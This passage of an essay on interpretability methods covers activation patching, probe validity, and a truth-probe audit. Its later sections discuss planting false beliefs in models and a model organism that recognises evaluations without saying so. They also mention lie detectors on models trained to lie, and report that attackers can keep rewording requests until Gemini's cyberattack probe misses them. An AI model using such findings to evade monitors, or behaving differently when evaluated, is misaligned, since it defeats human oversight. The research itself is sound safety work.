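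Their more general point is harder to answer. Activations vary across inputs in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, so even a direction the network uses will normally have an inert part. Makelov and colleagues accept that the boundaries depend partly on how the network is described. Rotating the toy network's middle layer gives the mixed direction the role h₃ had. They also accept that an MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, which a patch along one direction would separate. They think this is unlikely because their explanation implies that effective directions exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a network, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs contained cancelling signals.

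Which claim a researcher makes matters more than whether the label "illusion" is fair. The MLP direction can influence the answer, but the result for the whole MLP is evidence against the separate claim that the model normally sends information about name order through this MLP.

### When removing something changes nothing

Ablating a component can leave the output unchanged even if the network was using it. Suppose two components each contribute 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing only one leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network depends on neither.

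This is overdetermination, where each of several causes is enough to produce the same result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that other pathways in language models compensated for an ablated component. The compensating component may be inactive until the ablation. For example, GPT-2 Small has backup heads that behave somewhat like the heads that normally copy the right name.

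Allowing only simple models helps when several predictive models fit the same data, but it doesn't help with overdetermination, because each pathway really can produce the behaviour. Overdetermination requires more targeted interventions, such as removing components together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components removed at once. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

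Interventions on single components can also fail because the information is spread across several of them. Wu and colleagues trained a direction for name order on each attention head in layer 8 and got an interchange intervention accuracy of 0% for every head. The two most important heads together reached less than 20%, and the combined output of all the heads reached about 48%.

### Edits outside the normal range

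No input to the toy network could produce the activation (3, 2, 1), since every input gives (x, 0, x). Something similar happened in GPT-2. The MLP's output normally differs little between the two orders of names, but after the patch it differed strongly, in the opposite direction. Training adjusts a network's behaviour on activations that inputs produce, so the network's response to other activations may have little to do with how it usually works.

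Even setting an entry of the activation to zero can have this effect. Suppose an entry h always lies between 8 and 12, and a later neuron computes ReLU(5 − h). The neuron is inactive on every real input, but it outputs 5 when a researcher sets h to 0, and this may change the model's output. Replacing h with its average avoids the problem, because the average also lies between 8 and 12. But an average can also be a value that never occurs. If an entry is always either −1 or 1, for example, its average may be 0.

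Interchange interventions reduce the risk by using only values that the network computes for some input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a strict form of causal abstraction considers only interventions limited by what happens in the network on real inputs, while a more general form allows others too. But ordinary values can still make an abnormal combination. In the toy network, the patched activation takes its position along the mixed direction from the run on 5 and everything else from the run on 1, which together make (3, 2, 1).

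An abnormal activation may be acceptable to someone who only wants to control a model, as long as the resulting behaviour is good, but it is a problem for someone who wants to infer how the unedited model works.

### When almost any algorithm fits

To test a whole algorithm with interchange interventions, researchers usually search for a map that rearranges the activation space so that each of the algorithm's variables has its own coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak conditions, an arbitrarily complex map can make any algorithm for a task fit any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it.

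The proof works because the map itself can compute the algorithm. If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's intermediate variable and store it in a coordinate. When a researcher swaps that coordinate, the map only has to convert the result back into some activation for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. An overly powerful probe creates the same problem when it computes the Othello board from a list of moves.

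The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but in experiments the maps also succeeded on networks that don't. Sutter and colleagues used the task with Mary and John and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With a non-linear map, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on Pythia language models with random weights. They could also fit the algorithm to small trained models that had failed to learn the task. On a simpler yes-or-no task, where guessing gives about 50%, they reached over 80% on small random networks.

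Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that if a physical system runs a program whenever someone can map its states onto the program's, then running a program is trivial. Many philosophers replied that the map must also preserve causal relations. Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that this requirement isn't enough if any map is allowed, and Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows.

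The strictest option is to pair each of the algorithm's variables with its own group of neurons, without any rearrangement. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) formalizes this by dividing the network's variables into separate blocks and mapping each block's values onto the values of one variable in the algorithm. This is often too strict. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". No grouping of its neurons matched the expected algorithm, but a grouping did match after a rotation of the activation space.

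Most researchers therefore allow only linear maps. One justification is that later parts of a network can easily extract information in a linear format. Another is that Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a causal variable stored non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols non-linearly, so linear maps could miss a real variable. In the largest Pythia model tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive evidence for linear maps but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

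Linear maps don't always single out one algorithm either. Suppose a layer holds three inputs unchanged, as (x, y, z), and the next layer adds them in a single step. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 7) as the source, patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives (4, 5, 3) and an output of 12, which is the output expected if the network computes x + y first. Patching along (0, 0.71, 0.71) gives (1, 5.5, 6.5) and an output of 13, as expected if it computes y + z first. Both algorithms would get a perfect score on every pair of inputs, even though the network computes neither sum as an intermediate step.

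We can also require that the map work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map failed, so it had probably memorised something about the names. Wu and colleagues similarly criticise Makelov and colleagues' experiments on facts, which trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may only implement the rule "return the source's answer", in which case we learn little about the model from it.

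Researchers can defend these restrictions by appealing to what they want an explanation to do. If they want an explanation to predict the network's behaviour in new cases, a map that works only on its training examples has failed. Requiring each variable to have separate coordinates is harder to defend this way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that interchange intervention accuracy depends on this assumption, which real networks may not satisfy.

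### What a success and a failure each support

A successful intervention shows that changing this part of the activation in this way changes the output on inputs like those tested. It is better evidence that the network normally uses that part if the edited activations resemble ordinary ones, the effect remains after removing the direction's inert part, and the result holds for new inputs. Joshi and colleagues also recommend two tests. Copying an activation into a run that lacks a behaviour shows whether the activation is enough to produce it. Disrupting the activation in a run that has the behaviour gives evidence about whether it is needed. An activation can pass the first test and fail the second if backup pathways also produce the behaviour.

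If an intervention on a property doesn't change the output, the model may still use that property, because the information could have reached the output by another route. The more such routes the edit leaves intact, the weaker the evidence that the model doesn't use the property. Finding no effect after removing the property from the whole residual stream at a token is therefore stronger evidence than finding none after removing it from a single head, since everything that earlier layers pass on at that token goes through the stream. Even then, later layers may recover the information from other tokens through attention.

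These limits matter for the truth probe that gives the Great Wall sentence a reading of 0.9. Suppose a researcher pushes the activation towards "false" at the sentence's last token and the model's answers don't change. The probe may be tracking popularity, or the model may have no truth state. But the model may have stored a truth state at several tokens, in which case the push changed only one copy. The researcher should repeat the push at every token of the sentence before deciding that the probe is wrong about the network.

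## How is a readout's validity established in practice?

Researchers have no independent record of what a network represents, so they can check a readout only against other evidence that may also be misleading. It seems circular to validate a probe and an intervention by checking that each agrees with the other. Scientists had to solve a similar problem to measure temperature.

### Thermometers without a standard

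Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists chose a fluid for thermometers when they had no standard to test it against. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, reasoning that the mixture should be halfway between the two temperatures. Mercury thermometers came closest to reading that midpoint. But the test is valid only if warming water by a degree takes as much heat near freezing as near boiling, and nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted.

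In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault avoided such assumptions by checking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. An object can't have two temperatures at once, so some of the mercury readings had to be wrong. Agreement didn't prove that the air thermometers were accurate, but they were good enough for scientists to develop better theories of heat, which they then used to correct the thermometers.

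Regnault's test also works for readouts. If two truth probes trained on different topics rank the same sentences differently, at least one of them isn't tracking truth. Agreement shows only that the probes are reliable, since both can make the same mistake.

Even when a thermometer works, not every comparison between its readings is meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 30, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Similarly, a statement that a truth probe scores at 0.8 isn't necessarily twice as true as one it scores at 0.4. Without further evidence, a researcher can assume at most that the order of the readings is meaningful.

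### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have a closer version of the problem, because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea of construct validity. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as a theory of the measured property predicts. For example, scores on an anxiety test should rise before exams and fall after successful treatment. Cronbach and Meehl called the set of predicted relations a nomological network.

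Philosophers still disagree about what construct validity requires. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) defends the nomological account for capability benchmarks, partly because the rival causal account requires strong assumptions about what exists. The causal account is more attractive for readouts than for benchmarks, since researchers can change an activation and see what happens.

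In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske distinguished two kinds of evidence for a measure's validity. Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same property, such as an anxiety questionnaire and a clinician's ratings. Discriminant evidence shows that a score doesn't depend on some other property. An anxiety questionnaire that mostly measured reading ability would lack this second kind of evidence.

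A probe can be perfectly accurate and still lack discriminant validity. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof, which restaurant reviews can illustrate. Let T be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the food. Now compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.5N

Under s₂, reviews that praise the service score 1 or 1.5 and the others score 0 or 0.5, so both s₁ and s₂ separate the two groups perfectly. But rewriting only the remarks about the food changes s₂ and not s₁.

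Klein ran this test on real reviews, using edits that reversed the opinion of the food but not of the service. In the probes' training data, the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. The food edits moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average score gap between good and bad service, among probes on Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one. All the most accurate probes also responded strongly to edits that changed the service, so they would have passed a test that looked only for convergent evidence. When the two opinions were independent in the training data, the effect of the food edits fell to between 2% and 28% of the gap.

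Developers can use reviews where the two opinions conflict to choose a probe, without editing any text. When Klein chose the probe that did best on these reviews instead of the one that did best overall, the average effect of the food edits on Qwen fell from 69% to 54%. It fell to 34% when the candidates included probes from which Klein had removed information about food. But these checks cover only rival properties that someone has thought of.

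A broader check is to test each probe on many other concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), linear probes on the middle layers of two language models detected their own concepts almost perfectly but performed at chance on all the others.

### Four ways for a result to fail

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that apparently predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares this to methods that find explanations in random networks, and distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

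| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on chance or on arbitrary choices | Testing 200 directions at the 5% level gives about 10 false positives | Correct for the number of tests, vary the seed and the dataset, report intervals |
| Misspecification: no explanation of the permitted kind fits well | Fitting a linear probe to a property that isn't linear | Report how much error the best explanation leaves, and consider a wider class |
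| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two pathways can each produce the output | Restrict the explanations or add interventions, and report all the explanations that remain |
| Mismatch between estimand and claim | Presenting decodability as evidence that the network computes a property | State the estimand and compare with systems that lack the claimed mechanism |

Non-identifiability is the hardest problem to deal with, because more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose components A and B each copy a yes-or-no input, and the output is "yes" if either of them is "yes". A researcher looks for the smallest part of the network that still gives the right output when everything else is set to "no". A and B are each enough alone, and they are equally simple. Setting A to "yes" when the input is "no" makes the output "yes", which refutes the explanation that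 only B matters. Doing the same to B refutes the explanation that only A matters, so the researcher can conclude that both do. In a large network, researchers often don't know which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

### Comparison with random networks

To check whether a result depends on what a network has learned, researchers can repeat the whole analysis on copies with random weights. For a probe, this means fitting a new probe to each copy. If k of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

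p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

For example, if 3 out of 100 random networks match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes that predict from BERT's activations whether a film review is positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random copies of BERT. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers.

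Failing the test doesn't show that the information is absent. The random networks may contain it too, because it comes from the input, or the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. In the film-review experiment, BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers but never became significant.

The result also depends on which parts of the model researchers randomise. In one test on Pythia-160M, researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone predicted the latitude and longitude of places with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45, and R² fell to 0.38 after the random layers. By the final layers, the fully trained model predicted location clearly better than the models with random layers. Randomising the embeddings as well would instead have tested whether training had any effect on what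 the probe could find.

Comparing a probe's results with those from a random network rules out only the possibility that the random network would have done as well. A probe for how widely people believe a statement would pass this test easily, because a random network has learned nothing about people's beliefs. Passing therefore doesn't show that a probe tracks truth.

### Networks with known answers

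Circularity is less of a problem if researchers build the network themselves. Google DeepMind's Tracr, from 2023, compiles a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. The program's variables have known places in the activations, so researchers can check whether a method finds them. A failure is a serious warning about the method, but a success is weaker evidence that it will work on trained networks, because compiled networks keep their variables separate and trained networks may not. Synthetic tests of SAEs have a similar limitation.

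Another option is to train a network on a task whose best solution is known mathematically. *How High Is 0.6?* does this with meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect. Each study comes with an estimate and a measure of its sampling error. The right weight for a study depends on that error and on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the network has to infer. On data like those in training, the networks' prediction error was within 3% of the lowest achievable.

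In the largest network, a probe for the total of these weights, on a logarithmic scale, had an R² of 0.64. On data with more sampling error, this fell to 0.40, which might suggest that the network's representation had got worse. But a probe's score should be compared with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the full input:

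recovered share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Here the floor uses only the sampling errors. On the original data, the share was (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78. On the new data, it was (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82. The probe's score fell because the new data contained less information about the weights. In an ordinary language model, researchers can only estimate the floor and ceiling. If they estimate the ceiling too low, the probe will look better than it is.

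Researchers can also plant a false fact in a language model by training it on documents that take the fact for granted. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), truth probes tended to classify planted facts as true when the facts appeared as answers to multiple-choice questions. The effect was weaker in chat transcripts. But the probes also favoured the false version in transcripts when applied to the original model, which had not been trained on the planted facts, so they may simply have transferred poorly to chats. The probes' readings also changed sensibly in response to a warning that the model had been trained on false facts, falling more for facts the model had only been given in a prompt than for facts it had learned in training.

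Researchers who plant a fact in a model through training know what they trained it on, but not whether the model now treats the fact as true. If a probe classifies the fact as false, the probe may have failed, or the training may have changed what the model writes without changing what it treats as true. Researchers need evidence from behaviour and interventions to tell which happened.

Training of this kind can also leave side effects that a probe could learn to detect. Building the probes on the original model is one precaution against this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) builds ten linear probes this way, then tests them on a model made to recognise evaluations without mentioning them. It trains six of the probes on the original model's written reasoning from eight benchmarks, none of which appear in the test sets.

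A readout that succeeds on a deliberately altered model will also succeed on ordinary models only if the property takes a similar form in both. Cooney found that detectors for prompted lies did much worse on models trained to lie, which shows how easily this condition can fail.

### An audit of the truth probe

The truth probe from Marks and Tegmark is a good subject for a full audit because other researchers have tested the same idea on several models. The website *Mechanistic Validity* proposes standards for claims about circuits, under which a claim is only as strong as its least supported part, and that rule works for probes too.

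Marks and Tegmark claim that a direction in the activations of LLaMA-2-13B tracks whether the model treats a statement as true. They found the direction in layer 15, at the statement's final punctuation mark, using training statements about cities and the negations of those statements. They limit "truth" to the truth of simple factual statements and explicitly exclude deception, so even a perfect result would not justify using the direction as a general detector of deception.

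This claim needs two estimands. One is accuracy on new kinds of statements, which can support a claim about decodability. The other is the effect of adding the direction to the activations of false statements:

effect = (D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻).

D is the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". D⁺ is its value for true statements, D⁻ its value for false ones, and D* its value for false ones after the intervention. If D⁺, D⁻ and D* were 0.6, −0.4 and 0.45, the effect would be 0.85. A large effect is evidence that the direction can influence the model's answers, but neither estimand directly measures belief.

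The first controls test whether the wording or likelihood of the text explains the probes' success. The classifier trained only on words has already ruled out wording, but likelihood could still be the explanation, since a language model has to represent which text is likely. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained other probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. We can therefore conclude that the activations carry information about truth beyond wording and likelihood.

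The evidence so far supports a truth direction only for simple factual recall, at particular layers and in a particular format. Poulis and colleagues recently tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. When the prompt asked the model whether a statement was correct, the truth directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those found without the question.

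New data are a fair test only if the researcher has already fixed the layer, the threshold and the criterion for success. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud did this for claims about small recurrent networks by registering predictions before generating the test data. Thirteen of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed.

Rival concepts are the weakest part of the audit. The data still can't rule out that the probe tracks common belief instead of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests another rival, whether a statement is what the user expects. Llama-3.3-70B is prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements violate the user's expectations and are labelled as lies. With these labels, AUROC should be near 0 for a probe that tracks literal truth and near 1 for one that tracks expectations. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about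 0.55, which fits neither, so we can't yet call the property they track "truth" without qualification.

For a null model, researchers could keep LLaMA's trained embeddings, randomise its layers and repeat the transfer tests. The truth probe would probably do better on the trained model than on the randomised ones, since a classifier with access to the words did no better than chance on negated translations. That result would show that the trained layers contribute something, but not whether the probe tracks truth or one of the rival concepts.

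The intervention had an effect of 0.97 on true statements and 0.85 on false ones. But the direction for likely text, found in the same way, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because they intervened on Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood almost coincide. Repeating the interventions on negated translations would be a better test. The result supports the claim that the truth direction influences answers, but the influence isn't specific to truth.

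Some evidence also suggests that the most general truth direction isn't the one a model uses. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B with directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased its preference for correct answers on average, while steering with a general direction slightly reduced it. The general direction also partly represented sycophancy, which may explain the difference.

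The choice of training data adds much more uncertainty to these results than sampling error does. For 354 negated translations and an accuracy of 96%, sampling error is about 2 percentage points either way if the statements are independent. Marks and Tegmark report average effects without intervals, but they repeated the experiment with several training sets. For the same kind of probe in the same model, the effect on false statements ranged from 0.26 after training on number comparisons to 0.85 after training on cities and negations. Reporting the results honestly means giving that range along with the best result.

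### A probe for a stated purpose

Google uses activation probes in public versions of Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments that informed these probes, but don't say which design is in use. They tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with several kinds of data that differed from the training data.

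This table compares a simple linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with the design they selected for further experiments:

| Test data | Linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Attacks disguised as part of a story missed | 47.6% | 42.5% |
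| Ordinary short coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% |

The linear probe misses almost every attack in a long prompt, and tests on short prompts alone would not have revealed this. This is probably because the probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is zero. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, so the probe detects the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a typical length in this test, the average is about −1.0, so the probe misses it.

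The selected probe avoids this by taking the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. But a long prompt also gives harmless text more chances to produce a high score. Another design that relied on maximum scores caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

Circularity doesn't arise here in the same way, because the claim is about the request, not what Gemini represents, and security experts can label a request without looking inside the model. The harmless security questions, such as how a famous breach worked, also provide discriminant evidence because they resemble attacks in subject and vocabulary.

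Whether these error rates are good enough depends on how people use the probe. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would include 100 attacks. At the rates for short prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only 1.3% of its flags would be correct. These flags would be a poor basis for banning users, but they could help decide which requests need a closer look, using little compute. Kramár and colleagues found that passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

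None of this shows that Gemini has a concept of a cyberattack, that the probe reads it, or that Gemini uses whatever the probe reads. The probe can still work as a monitor if those claims are false, as long as future requests resemble the tested ones. They may not, because attackers can keep rewording a request until the probe misses it. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt in this way.
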